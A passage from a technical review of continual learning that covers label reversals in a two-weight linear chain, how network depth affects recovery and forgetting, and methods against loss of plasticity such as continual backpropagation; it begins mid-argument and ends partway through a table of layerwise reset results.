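Here $\lambda$ corresponds to *d*. In theory, reversal fails only when $\lambda = 0$. In the paper's simulations, the number of steps needed for a reversal rose sharply around that value. When $|\lambda|$ is large, the network learns like a shallow one. The chain does the same when |*d*| is large, because $\sqrt{d^2+4u^2}$ is then nearly constant and the equation reduces to that of a single weight with its learning rate multiplied by |*d*|.

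Dominé and colleagues also changed the balance of trained networks by making one layer larger and the other smaller, without changing the overall map. They then retrained the networks on three new tasks, including a reversal, and those with $\lambda = 0$ were the slowest on all three. In the chain, replacing weights of 1 and 1 with 1.27 and 0.79 leaves the output at 1 but reduces the reversal time from infinity to 2.0.

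A network that starts with very small weights still has nearly balanced layers after learning its first task, because gradient flow conserves the difference between the layers. If the two weights start at 0.01 and 0, *d* is 0.0001, and a later reversal takes about 11.3 units of time. But the theory covers only linear networks, and Braun and colleagues found that networks with nonlinear units quickly become unbalanced.

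### How noise and rounding errors allow escape

When *a* and *b* are close to zero, the equations for the two-weight chain become $da/dt \approx -b$ and $db/dt \approx -a$. The sum *a* + *b* then shrinks as $e^{-t}$, while the difference *a* − *b* grows as $e^{t}$. Any nonzero difference eventually grows large enough to move the chain away from the saddle.

Simulations of large networks escape even when the theory predicts they never will, because computers round numbers. If the two weights differ by $10^{-16}$, roughly a rounding error in double precision, the reversal time is about 38. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 3,800 updates, compared with 300 for a single weight.

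According to Braun and colleagues, any noise will push the network off the saddle. In the chain, it depends on where the noise enters. Noisy labels change the error $e = u - y$, where *y* is the label, and both weights use the same error. One ordinary update with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

$$a - b \leftarrow (1+\alpha e)(a-b), \qquad a + b \leftarrow (1-\alpha e)(a+b)$$

and multiplying the two gives

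$$d \leftarrow (1-\alpha^2e^2)\,d$$

Label noise slowly removes any imbalance *d* between the two weights, though weights that are already equal stay equal however noisy the labels are. With a noise variance of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, *d* falls to about 37% of its value over 10,000 examples. A long period without a shift can therefore make recovery from the next one slightly slower. Weight decay, applied equally to both weights, also reduces the imbalance.

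A disturbance must affect the two weights differently to free a balanced chain. In a full network, rounding does this because the two layers contain different numbers and so pick up different errors. Unequal learning rates also free the chain. If *a* learns half as fast as *b*, the conserved quantity becomes $a^2 - b^2/2$, which is 0.5 when both weights start at 1, and the reversal takes 3.4.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the noise that comes from drawing random examples one batch at a time. For a mode of strength *u* in a balanced network with *L* layers, they found that its variance is proportional to

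$$\left[2(s-u)^2 + \sigma^2\right]u^{\,4-4/L}$$

where *s* is the target strength and $\sigma^2$ measures label noise. The variance goes to zero with *u*, so this noise is weakest near the saddle, where the network most needs a push. In their experiments, noise changed how long each mode took to learn but not the overall pattern of plateaus and rapid improvements. These networks were learning a first task from small weights, and the formula assumes that the layers stay balanced, so it cannot show how noise might unbalance them.

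### When learned features speed up a reversal

One can also argue that earlier learning should make a reversal easier. Psychologists have found that animals that keep practising a task after mastering it sometimes learn its reversal in fewer trials than animals that stopped at mastery. They call this the overtraining reversal effect, but have disputed how widely it holds across species and tasks.

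*Do Mice Grok?* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) attributes the effect to feature reuse. The paper reanalyses brain recordings from four mice that had learned to pick out one odour from hundreds of others and then continued training for weeks. The mice's behaviour stayed the same, but their brain responses to the target odour became easier to tell apart from their responses to the other odours. A brain or network whose features already separate two classes well can learn the opposite answers by changing only how it reads those features.

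For a network, the argument starts from the table of similarities between the features of each pair of examples, $K_{ij} = \phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$. Freeze the features, train only the output weights on the reversed labels −*y*, and start from an output of zero. The squared error is then

$$y^{\top}e^{-2Kt}\,y$$

The error falls faster when the features are well aligned with the labels, and training tends to align them. In the two-weight chain, freezing the features means fixing *a*, so the output obeys $du/dt = a^2(-1-u)$ and $K = a^2$.

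Assuming the output starts at zero slightly favours the trained network. A network that has learned *y* starts at *y*, which is twice as far from −*y* as zero is. In the chain with *a* = 1, the extra distance adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the recovery time.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a simulated network with one hidden layer to separate one odour from 200 others, then reversed the labels and retrained only the output weights. The network reached a low test error after the reversal. A network with random hidden weights, which also trained only its output weights, never did.

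The chain can reproduce both results. In the table below, *d* is 0.0001, and the times are again those needed to reach −0.9.

| Starting weights | Both weights learn | Only *b* learns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: *a* and *b* both close to 1 | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| Untrained: *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0 | 6.4 | about 23,000 |

When both weights learn, earlier training on the opposite target slows the chain. The trained chain must first return to an output of zero, where its weights are exactly those of the untrained chain. When only *b* learns, earlier training makes the chain much faster, because the untrained chain's *a* is fixed at a tiny value. So the two bodies of work disagree mainly because they let different weights change and compare the trained network with different alternatives, either a fully trainable new network that can build its own features or a new network whose random features are frozen.

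The mouse study also does not test the overtraining effect itself. Its simulation compares a trained network with a random one, rather than a network trained far past mastery with one that stopped at mastery. The mice never had to learn a reversal. In the two-weight chain, extra training does not help when both weights learn, because it leaves *d* unchanged.

A network may benefit from features it has already learned even when they are not frozen. The addition networks of Sager and colleagues learned renamed answers faster than new networks did, even though every layer was free to change. Those networks were nonlinear and had many hidden units, so a change of labels did not necessarily drive all their useful features towards zero. The chain has only one feature, and when both weights learn, the gradient weakens that feature just when the output weight depends on it.

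## Do deeper networks recover more slowly in experiments?

Very deep networks often do worse than shallower ones in streams with abrupt shifts, but no experiment has cleanly shown that depth itself slows recovery. In the most direct evidence, from 2017, part of the deeper networks' disadvantage comes from slow learning at the start of the stream and from one network that probably failed to train. Later studies mostly measure forgetting or final accuracy, and their results on depth conflict.

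### Networks of 2 to 20 layers

In *Online Deep Learning*, Sahoo, Pham and colleagues (2017) trained fully connected networks on long streams, one example at a time. (They are a different group from the Sahoo and colleagues who studied layer choice.) Two of the streams contained abrupt shifts. Each had 4.5 million examples in three equal parts. A random network with six or eight hidden layers generated the data in each part, so each shift changed the rule linking inputs to labels. The first stream returned to its original rule in the last part, while the second used three different rules. A third stream of 5 million examples kept one such rule throughout.

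The table gives the share of wrong predictions over each whole stream, in per cent.

| Layers | No shift | First shifting stream | Second shifting stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 40.70 | 43.60 | 42.70 |
| 2 | 39.76 | 41.46 | 37.97 |
| 3 | 39.36 | 41.15 | 37.72 |
| 4 | 39.20 | 41.10 | 37.66 |
| 8 | 39.36 | 41.45 | 38.29 |
| 16 | 40.25 | 42.04 | 39.39 |
| 20 | 44.72 | 49.28 | 49.25 |

The 20-layer network probably failed to train at all on the shifting streams, where it did worse than a linear model. A "highway" network of the same depth, which has gates that let signals bypass layers, had exactly the same error as the plain network on each stream. Two different designs are unlikely to match so closely unless each gave nearly the same answer to every input. A plain 20-layer network trained with Nesterov momentum and a learning rate one-tenth as large had an error of 41.91% on the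 first shifting stream, slightly better than the plain 16-layer network. So 20 layers were not too many for this stream under different training settings.

Without the 20-layer network, depth has little effect. On the first shifting stream, the best and worst of the remaining networks differ by less than one percentage point, and those with two and eight layers almost tie.

Cumulative error also counts mistakes unrelated to recovery, including those made while the network first learns from random weights. Comparing the shifting streams with the stream without a shift gives a rough check. If a deep network made as many more mistakes than the four-layer network after each shift as it did at the start, its total excess would be about three times as large in the shifting streams, which have three rules to learn in turn. The next table gives this excess for each deep network.

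| Layers | No shift | First shifting stream | Second shifting stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,000 | 15,750 | 28,350 |
| 16 | 52,500 | 42,300 | 77,850 |

The eight-layer network's penalty grew two to three and a half times, which is consistent with slower recovery, but the 16-layer network's penalty was smaller on the first shifting stream than with no shift. This comparison can't show whether deeper networks recover more slowly, because the rules may differ in difficulty and the paper gives one figure per network, with no spread across random starts. Sahoo and colleagues also plotted error over time and concluded from the curves that the deepest networks struggle when the rule changes, but they did not calculate recovery times from the curves.

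The plain networks all used a learning rate of 0.01, chosen because it gave the best final error. The paper doesn't report results at other rates, and the rate with the lowest error over millions of examples may not be the one that gives the fastest recovery. With 100 units in each hidden layer, going from 2 layers to 20 also increases the number of weights from about 5,000 to about 185,000, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size.

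### Shallow networks lead early, deeper ones later

The ranking changes with time on Higgs, a stream of 5 million particle physics examples with no deliberate shift. The table gives the error in per cent.

| Layers | First 25,000 examples | Examples 500,000 to 750,000 | Examples 3 to 4 million | Whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.84 | 27.97 | 26.68 | 27.24 |
| 4 | 37.21 | 27.75 | 26.17 | 26.88 |
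| 8 | 38.08 | 27.94 | 26.13 | 26.82 |
| 16 | 45.50 | 28.31 | 26.42 | 27.31 |

In the first 25,000 examples, the eight-layer network made about 560 more mistakes than the three-layer one. Between examples 3 million and 4 million, it made 5.5 fewer mistakes per thousand examples than the three-layer network. At that rate, it would make up the 560 in about 100,000 examples. The 16-layer network started with about 2,400 more mistakes than the three-layer one and later made only 2.6 fewer per thousand, so it would need more than 900,000 examples to catch up, and it never did so during the stream.

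These figures suggest that shallow networks suit streams with frequent shifts, because a deeper network may not have time to make up for its slow start before the next shift. But the figures are for networks learning from random weights. After a shift, a network starts from trained weights, which can speed up or slow down the new learning, as in the chain of scalar weights.

Plain networks with few layers also did better in a single pass over 5 million generated variations of MNIST digit images, again without a shift. Three layers gave the lowest error, 1.90%, compared with 2.32% for 16 layers.

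### Hedge Backpropagation

Nobody knows the best depth before a stream begins, and the Higgs results suggest that it changes during the stream. Sahoo and colleagues therefore propose Hedge Backpropagation, which trains one deep network that makes predictions at several depths at once. Their version has 20 layers, with a separate output classifier attached to each of the 19 hidden layers, so the classifiers range in depth from 2 to 20.

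Let $f_l(x)$ be the probabilities from the classifier on hidden layer *l*, and $\omega_l$ its share of the vote. All the shares start at 1/19. The network's prediction is the weighted average

$$F(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{19} \omega_l\, f_l(x)$$

Once the true label arrives, each classifier has a loss $\ell_l$ between 0 and 1. The algorithm then shrinks each share according to that loss:

$$\omega_l \leftarrow \omega_l\,\beta^{\,\ell_l}, \qquad \beta = 0.99$$

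This is the Hedge rule, a standard way to combine the advice of several experts. The algorithm raises any share below about 0.0105 to that value and rescales all the shares to add up to 1.

The same example also trains the weights. Each classifier's own output weights take a gradient step multiplied by its share. The weights of hidden layer *l* affect every classifier at or above that layer, so their update adds up the gradients from all of them:

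$$W_l \leftarrow W_l - \alpha \sum_{j \ge l} \omega_j\, \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial W_l}$$

The early layers therefore receive gradients from nearby classifiers as well as from the top of the network.

The floor keeps the deep classifiers learning while they still perform poorly, and it should also help after a shift. Suppose a classifier's loss is 0.01 higher than the leader's for 1.5 million examples. Without a floor, its share would end up about $10^{65}$ times smaller than the leader's, and if its loss then became 0.01 lower than the leader's, it would need another 1.5 million examples to catch up. With the floor, the leader's share can be at most about 77 times larger. If the trailing classifier's loss then becomes 0.1 lower than the leader's, it catches up after about 4,300 examples. That is quick for a stream with 1.5 million examples per rule, but too slow for the one in which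 Elsayed and Mahmood shuffle the labels every 2,500 examples.

Hedge Backpropagation had a lower cumulative error than every plain network on all six streams in the study. On the two shifting streams, its error was 40.79% and 37.39%, or 0.31 and 0.27 points below the best plain network. The gain was 0.24 points on the synthetic stream without a shift and 0.67 points on Higgs. Since the method helped about as much without shifts, these totals are weak evidence that it speeds recovery. Averaging many classifiers' predictions may account for some of the gain.

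The method does protect against choosing too many layers. On Higgs, increasing the depth from 12 to 30 layers raised its error only from 26.09% to 26.20%, but raised the error of plain networks from 26.92% to 47.70%. It does this partly by not using its full depth. The shallowest classifier had the largest share at first, and classifiers with five to seven layers had the largest shares later in the stream. At the very beginning, a separate shallow network still did better.

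### Recent experiments with new pixels and new labels

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how many examples networks of different depths need to recover from transposed inputs or swapped labels, so the recent evidence on both shifts is indirect.

For changed inputs, the closest experiment is in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (Kong and Sutton, 2026). It trained networks one image at a time on permuted MNIST, with a new permutation every 10,000 or 40,000 images. The fixed networks varied in depth and width but shared one learning rate, 0.001. The paper plots online accuracy for each permutation, which depends on both how fast a network recovers and how accurate it becomes afterwards.

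Its growing networks allow a more informative comparison. In one design, each new hidden unit receives signals from the pixels and all earlier hidden units, so each addition adds a layer. In another, new units receive signals only from the pixels, so the network always has two layers. Both designs stayed accurate over a long series of permutations. The extra depth evidently did no great harm, but the deep version had direct connections from the pixels to the outputs, so it never had to rely on its longest paths.

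*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that depth can help when labels change. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs for 75,000 updates before each change. When the experimenters permuted the classes, deeper networks, with up to 12 layers, did better than shallower ones, even though the learning rate was tuned for a depth of four. When each image received its own random label, deeper networks had more trouble, starting with the first set of labels.

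A deeper network may gain more from features it has already learned, which stay useful when classes are permuted but much less so when labels are random. The main results give accuracy at the end of each period, which depends partly on how fast the network learns. In the paper's learning curves, networks that had lost plasticity often improved more slowly rather than levelling off at a worse loss. But 75,000 updates on repeated data are very different from a single pass, and a network could recover slowly at first and still end the period with higher accuracy.

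*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) is further evidence that depth alone doesn't explain slow recovery. Linear networks with 1 to 16 layers stayed trainable through a sequence of simple tasks, and some extra depth helped. Networks with rectified units learned the first few tasks much better but eventually fell behind linear networks at every depth tested. These results don't contradict the theory of reversals, which predicts a complete stall only for perfectly balanced linear layers.

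### Forgetting at different depths

Researchers have studied how depth affects forgetting much more thoroughly than how it affects recovery. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025) developed a theory for very wide networks that learn tasks in sequence. A simplified version treats the hidden layers as fixed random features and trains only the output weights. The network fits each task exactly with the smallest possible change to its weights.

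Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the normalised output weights that would solve each task alone. The theory calls them rule vectors. A matrix $\mathcal{P}_{12}$ measures how far the hidden features of the two tasks overlap. Two numbers then describe how the tasks are related:

$$\gamma_{\text{RF}} = V_2^{\top}\mathcal{P}_{12}V_2, \qquad \gamma_{\text{rule}} = V_2^{\top}\mathcal{P}_{12}V_1$$

Relevant-feature similarity, $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$, is high when the features that matter for the labels are common to both tasks. Rule similarity, $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$, is high when both tasks also use those features in the same way. Short-term forgetting is the error on task 1 after learning task 2, as a share of the squared size of the labels:

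$$F_{2,1} = 2\,(\gamma_{\text{RF}} - \gamma_{\text{rule}})$$

Forgetting is therefore large when the tasks use the same features in conflicting ways, and small otherwise.

A complete reversal of labels coded as +1 and −1 is the extreme case. With the same images, $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$ is 1 and $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ is −1, so the forgetting is 4 at any depth. Any network that fits the reversed labels is wrong by 2 on every old example, which gives a squared error of 4.

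Shan and colleagues compared networks with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 hidden layers on tasks made from digits, letters, clothing and photographs. Some sequences permuted some of the pixels and others introduced new classes. Short-term forgetting fell with every increase in depth. In the theory, it falls because the features relevant to different tasks overlap less in deeper networks.

Over longer sequences, forgetting of the first task approximately followed

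$$F_{t,1} = F_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-(t-1)/\tau_F}\right)$$

where *t* counts the tasks learned so far. The time constant $\tau_F$ rose with depth in the sequences examined, which permuted 5% to 15% of the pixels. Deeper networks thus forgot more gradually, but their forgetting kept accumulating over more tasks. The final level, $F_{\max}$, depended less on depth and may be lowest at an intermediate one.

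A test after two tasks can therefore exaggerate the benefit of depth. For example, if forgetting eventually reaches 0.30 in two networks, with a time constant of 2 tasks in the first and 10 tasks in the second, then after the second task it is 0.12 in the first network and 0.03 in the second. After the eleventh task it is 0.30 and 0.19, and the difference eventually disappears.

Experiments with ordinary networks found the opposite effect of depth. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) trained networks on five versions of MNIST, rotated from 0 to 90 degrees, making five passes through each. They chose the best training settings for each network. The table compares networks of roughly similar size.

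| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Weights and biases | Average forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 217,000 | 35.4 |
| 2 | 256 | 269,000 | 31.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 664,000 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 512 | 670,000 | 29.6 |

They suggest that deeper networks send larger gradients to their early layers, which moves those weights further from the old solution. During training on the fifth rotation, the first-layer gradient was almost three times as large in the eight-layer network as in the two-layer network. Amplifying the gradient by about 20% in each of the six extra layers would be enough to produce that difference. A larger gradient could also help the first layer adapt faster to new inputs, so greater forgetting does not imply slower recovery.

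Lu, Yuan and colleagues compared residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its input, in *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025). The networks differed in depth but all had about 11 million weights, and they replayed stored images while learning ten new classes at a time. An 18-layer network was more accurate on new classes than a wider 10-layer one, at 86.4% against 83.4%, but it lost more accuracy on earlier classes, at 35.8 percentage points against 33.2. Increasing the depth to 26 layers changed both figures by less than 0.3 points. In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022), fully connected networks learned new tasks only marginally better when depth rose from 2 to 8 layers, and they forgot more.

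Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, offer a possible reason for the conflict over forgetting. They found that widening a network reduces forgetting only when it makes the network "lazier", meaning that its hidden features change less during training. The theory of Shan and colleagues describes networks whose features hardly change, so its result for depth may not carry over to networks whose features change substantially. This remains a conjecture, because Graldi and colleagues varied width and not depth.

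The amount of data may matter too. In *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (2026), a study of navigation by smell, deeper networks outperformed wider and shallower ones in nearly every experiment. The paper attributes this to its small training sets and predicts that wider networks would do better than deeper ones with more data.

### A controlled test of depth

A clean experiment could train a network on MNIST in a single pass, starting with 30,000 upright digits and their usual labels. Three copies of the trained network would then learn from the other 30,000 images. One copy would get transposed images and another would get two labels swapped, with no signal that the data had changed. The third would continue without a shift, to show how much the network would have improved without one.

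Each depth needs its own learning rate. Saxe and colleagues did this for linear networks by trying twenty rates at each depth and keeping the one that gave the fastest learning. In a stream, the rate should stay the same before and after the shift, because the learner gets no warning. Experimenters should choose the rate with one set of random seeds and measure recovery with another. They should also publish the results for every rate, so that readers can check that the best one was not at the edge of the range.

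Matching the number of weights creates a complication of its own. The table shows fully connected networks with about 200,000 weights, leaving out biases.

| Layers | Units per hidden layer | Total weights | Share in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 252 | 200,088 | 99% |
| 4 | 175 | 200,200 | 69% |
| 8 | 128 | 199,936 | 50% |
| 16 | 94 | 198,340 | 37% |

The deeper networks have a narrower first layer, which is the layer that has to change after a transposition. A second series with 128 units in every hidden layer would keep the first layer the same size, though the total would grow from about 102,000 to 331,000 weights. An effect that appears in both series is more likely to come from depth. All the layers should stay trainable, since *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) treats the number of trainable layers as a separate experimental variable.

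Experiments should test every network with more than two layers both with and without residual connections. If only the networks without them recover slowly, the likely cause is how gradients pass through many layers. Experiments should also train each network from random weights on the new data alone. If deep networks are slow both from random weights and after earlier training, they are harder to train in general. If they are slow only after earlier training, the old weights are causing the slowdown, as in the chain of scalar weights.

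Experimenters should report the whole recovery curve, as Gerson and colleagues did in their abrupt-shift tests. Testing on 10,000 held-out images with the new transformation or labels would give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points at 90% accuracy and avoid the delay that a moving window causes. Experimenters should also report the time to reach several thresholds, the number of correct predictions lost and, after a label swap, accuracy on the eight unchanged digits. They should count networks that never learned the original digits as training failures rather than slow recoveries, to avoid the ambiguity of the 20-layer result from 2017.

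The number of seeds needed depends on how much recovery times vary. If they vary by about 30% between seeds, detecting a 25% difference between two depths with 80% probability takes about 30 seeds per depth. Detecting a 10% difference takes about 155. Networks of this size take little compute to train, so even 155 seeds per depth is practical.

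## Does recovery get slower after many changes, and what prevents it?

After each of the first few abrupt shifts, a network often learns the new task as well as it learned its first one, or better. Over hundreds of shifts, it tends to get worse at learning new tasks. Several methods prevent this loss of plasticity, but few experiments show whether they also shorten the recovery from a single shift.

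### Hundreds of permutations of MNIST

Dohare and colleagues ran a permuted-MNIST experiment with up to 800 permutations of 60,000 images each. The main network had three hidden layers of 2,000 units and learned by plain gradient descent. Its online accuracy rose from one permutation to the next early on, then fell steadily over all the later ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, reports a decline under a wide range of conditions.

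| What varied | Values | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | several, with 0.003 the best | 800 permutations | Accuracy rose, then fell |
| Units per hidden layer | 100, 1,000 and 10,000 | 150 permutations | Narrow networks declined most, but even the widest declined somewhat |
| Images per permutation | 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million | 48 million images | Accuracy fell even when changes were rare |

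The paper gives exact figures for Continual ImageNet, in which a network learns to tell apart two classes of photographs, then another two, and so on, with 250 passes through each pair's training images. In the preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. A learning rate of 0.01 gave the best accuracy on the first two tasks, but accuracy at that rate later fell below the linear network's. The best learning rate for the first shift can therefore be a poor choice for a long series of shifts.

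Accuracy per permutation can fall because recovery takes longer or because the network recovers just as quickly but levels off lower. The imaginary learner A from earlier lost 425 predictions after a shift. If it recovered half as fast, it would lose another 425, which would lower its accuracy by 4.3 points over 10,000 images but by only 0.7 points over 60,000. A fall of several points over 60,000 images therefore means that recovery has slowed by thousands of images, that the final level has dropped, or both. The CIFAR-10 learning curves described earlier suggest that slower learning is part of the explanation.

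The early rise matters for short streams, such as Smith's stream of transposed digits and swapped labels, which has only two shifts. Dohare and colleagues note that a small number of tasks may cause no loss of plasticity.

### What changes inside the network

With plain gradient descent, a network that has learned hundreds of tasks differs from a new one only in its weights. Dohare and colleagues tracked three changes in the weights and hidden units as accuracy fell.

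The number of dead hidden units also grew. A rectified unit is dead if it outputs zero on every image. Its gradient is then also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 permutations. Dohare and colleagues argue that a dead unit in the first layer stays dead forever in this stream because pixel values are never negative. Its permanent death is certain only if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative. A unit with some positive weights could become active again if a new permutation moved bright pixels onto them.

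The average size of the weights also grew. Networks with large weights often learn more slowly, partly because large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. The steep directions limit the learning rate, which makes progress slow in the shallow ones.

Finally, the hidden units became more redundant. To measure this, the researchers collected the activations of a layer on 2,000 images in a matrix and calculated its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much the activations vary along independent directions. The effective rank is

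$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.2 because one direction dominates. With a lower effective rank, the network starts the next task with fewer distinct features to build on.

These three measures don't fully explain the decline. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, stopped the weights from growing and reduced the loss of plasticity, even though units kept dying and the effective rank kept falling. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, all three measures were about the same as with plain gradient descent, but accuracy fell more. With Adam, about 60% of the units died and the fall in accuracy was catastrophic. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and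 adds random noise, prevented almost all of the decline, but only with the right amount of noise.

### The spectral-collapse account

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes a single mechanism behind these symptoms. Its theory treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its weights. Let *r* be the list of errors on all the training examples. With squared error, *K* gradient steps on the whole training set change it to

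$$r_K = (I - \alpha G)^K\, r_0$$

Each entry of *G* is the dot product of the gradients of two outputs, so it measures how much a step that changes one output also changes the other. Along an eigenvector of *G* with eigenvalue $\mu$, the error shrinks by a factor of $(1-\alpha\mu)^K$. To shrink it to a fraction $\gamma$ within *K* steps, the eigenvalue must be at least

$$\mu_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\alpha K}$$

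For example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, reducing the error along a direction a thousandfold requires an eigenvalue of at least 0.069. The paper counts the directions that meet this condition. If training on earlier tasks reduces their number, more of the error on a new task may lie in directions that the network learns too slowly. The network would still learn any direction with a nonzero eigenvalue given enough steps, so in this theory loss of plasticity is mainly slow recovery.

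The theory also gives a second reason why a new network finds every pixel permutation equally hard. Applying the same permutation $\Pi$ to two images leaves their dot product unchanged:

$$(\Pi x)^{\top}(\Pi x') = x^{\top}x'$$

In a very wide network with random weights, *G* depends on the images only through their lengths and dot products, which are the same under every permutation, so *G* is too. After a network has learned hundreds of permutations, the next one is harder to learn because of how earlier training changed the weights. Switching permutations still matters because it forces the network to retrain repeatedly.

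The evidence for the mechanism is mostly correlational. In a linearised network with 1,000 hidden units on permuted MNIST, training accuracy and the number of fast directions fell together. On Continual ImageNet, networks whose loss had curvature in more directions at the start of a task reached higher test accuracy by the end of it.

Curvature also doesn't reliably predict learning speed in classifiers. With softmax outputs, the curvature for a label with probability *p* is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.02 at *p* = 0.98. A confident network therefore has low curvature whether it is right or wrong. Just after a label swap, the network is confidently wrong, so the gradient is large and learning can start quickly despite the low curvature.

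The paper's own remedy, L2-ER, combines L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, with a term that rewards high effective rank. It kept plasticity on all four benchmarks, three with images and one with a simulated walking robot. The effective-rank term alone failed on all four, while L2 regularization alone failed only on Continual ImageNet. L2 regularization therefore seems to account for most of the benefit.

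### Gradual against abrupt change

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* tested whether the decline depends on abrupt transitions. In its main experiment, a network memorised random labels for 5,120 MNIST images, making 240 passes through them before the labels changed. When the labels changed abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

The gradual version puts 50 intermediate steps between one set of labels and the next. It first blends each old label with a uniform distribution *u*, which gives every digit a probability of 10%, and then blends *u* with the new label:

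$$y_a = \begin{cases}(1-2a)\,y_{\text{old}} + 2a\,u & \text{if } a \le \tfrac12\\[2pt] (2a-1)\,y_{\text{new}} + (2-2a)\,u & \text{if } a > \tfrac12\end{cases}$$

When *a* rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, networks mostly stayed accurate, with a minor decline after about 35 tasks. Steps of 0.5 gave less protection. On a language task with a changing letter code, abrupt changes reduced the test score to 20% after 50 tasks. Gradually replacing old examples with new ones largely prevented this decline.

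The loss of accuracy also depended on the type of task. When the pixels of EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, were abruptly permuted, test accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks. The collapse to chance on random labels is therefore weak evidence of how severe the problem is in other streams.

The paper concludes that benchmarks should control how abrupt their changes are, because abrupt changes may exaggerate the problem for systems in a slowly changing world. But halfway through the blended transition every image has the same target, so training pushes the network to unlearn its earlier answers and give the same output for every image. Some of the benefit may come from this unlearning rather than from the gradual change itself. The language task avoids this complication because it mixes examples.

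The paper also suggests artificially smoothing abrupt transitions. An online learner can't do this when labels are swapped without warning, because blending requires both the old and the new label for each image, and mixing requires stored examples.

The paper argues theoretically that a small change moves the minimum of the loss only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. The proof assumes that each change amounts to a small linear transformation of the weights, and that gradient descent gets close to the new minimum before the next change. Blending two pixel arrangements roughly fits the first assumption, because it is equivalent to a linear change in the first-layer weights. Giving every image a new random label generally doesn't fit it, although gradual change helped most in that experiment.

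A network can still lose plasticity when change is slow. In an experiment by Dohare and colleagues, each input was a list of zeros and ones. Some of these bits stayed fixed for long periods, with one of them flipping at regular intervals, and the rest were random in every example. The rule that produced the correct answers never changed. Over 3 million examples, the error first fell and then rose with all six activation functions tested (the functions a hidden unit applies to its weighted input). With rectified and tanh units it rose to the level of a linear model. The rule had 100 hidden units and the learner only five, so the learner had to keep adjusting its approximation. It also saw each example once, whereas the networks in the study of gradual change made hundreds of passes through their data.

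### Continual backpropagation

Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues developed, adds a small number of resets to ordinary gradient descent. It keeps a running score, called utility, for each hidden unit *i*:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|, \qquad \eta = 0.99$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A unit scores highly if its output and outgoing weights are large in magnitude. If a unit dies, its score falls by 1% per example, to about a hundredth of its old value after 460 examples.

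After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates the score and age of each unit.
2. It sets aside units younger than a threshold, such as 100 updates, so that new units have time to become useful.
3. At a fixed average rate, it picks the remaining unit with the lowest score.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

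The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's predictions. Removing the old unit can change them slightly, but its low score means it contributed little. With 2,000 units per layer and a replacement rate of 0.0001, the algorithm resets one unit per layer every five images. Over 60,000 images, that is about 12,000 resets per layer, so it must reset many units more than once.

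The preprint uses a more elaborate score, which subtracts the unit's average output and divides by the total size of its incoming weights:

$$\frac{|h_i - \bar h_i|\,\sum_k |w_{ik}|}{\sum_j |w_{ji}|}$$

Subtracting the average gives a low score to a unit whose output is constant, since a bias could replace it. Dividing by the incoming weights $w_{ji}$ gives higher scores to units with small incoming weights, because those units can change their response more quickly.

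On permuted MNIST, continual backpropagation was the only method in the preprint's comparison whose accuracy did not decline. It kept the weights small, the effective rank high and almost all the units alive. On Continual ImageNet, its accuracy was higher after 5,000 tasks than on the first task. These results show that the method prevents a decline over many tasks, but not that it shortens recovery from the first shift, when a network has few dead units to replace.

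### Which layers benefit from resets

In the bachelor's thesis *Layerwise Perspective into Continual Backpropagation*, Jučas (2025) tested resets in one layer at a time. The networks had 100 units per hidden layer and learned 1,100 permutations of MNIST, 10,000 images each. The table gives online accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last 15% of the permutations.

| Network | Resets in all hidden layers | First hidden layer only | Last hidden layer only |
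|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers, rectified units | 87.0 | 86.8 | 81.9 |
| 5 hidden layers, rectified units | 84.6 | 83.2 | 61.0 |
| 8 hidden layers, rectified units | 82.9 | 82.5 | 65.5 |
| 5 hidden layers, tanh units | 69.2 | 69.1 | 68.6 |
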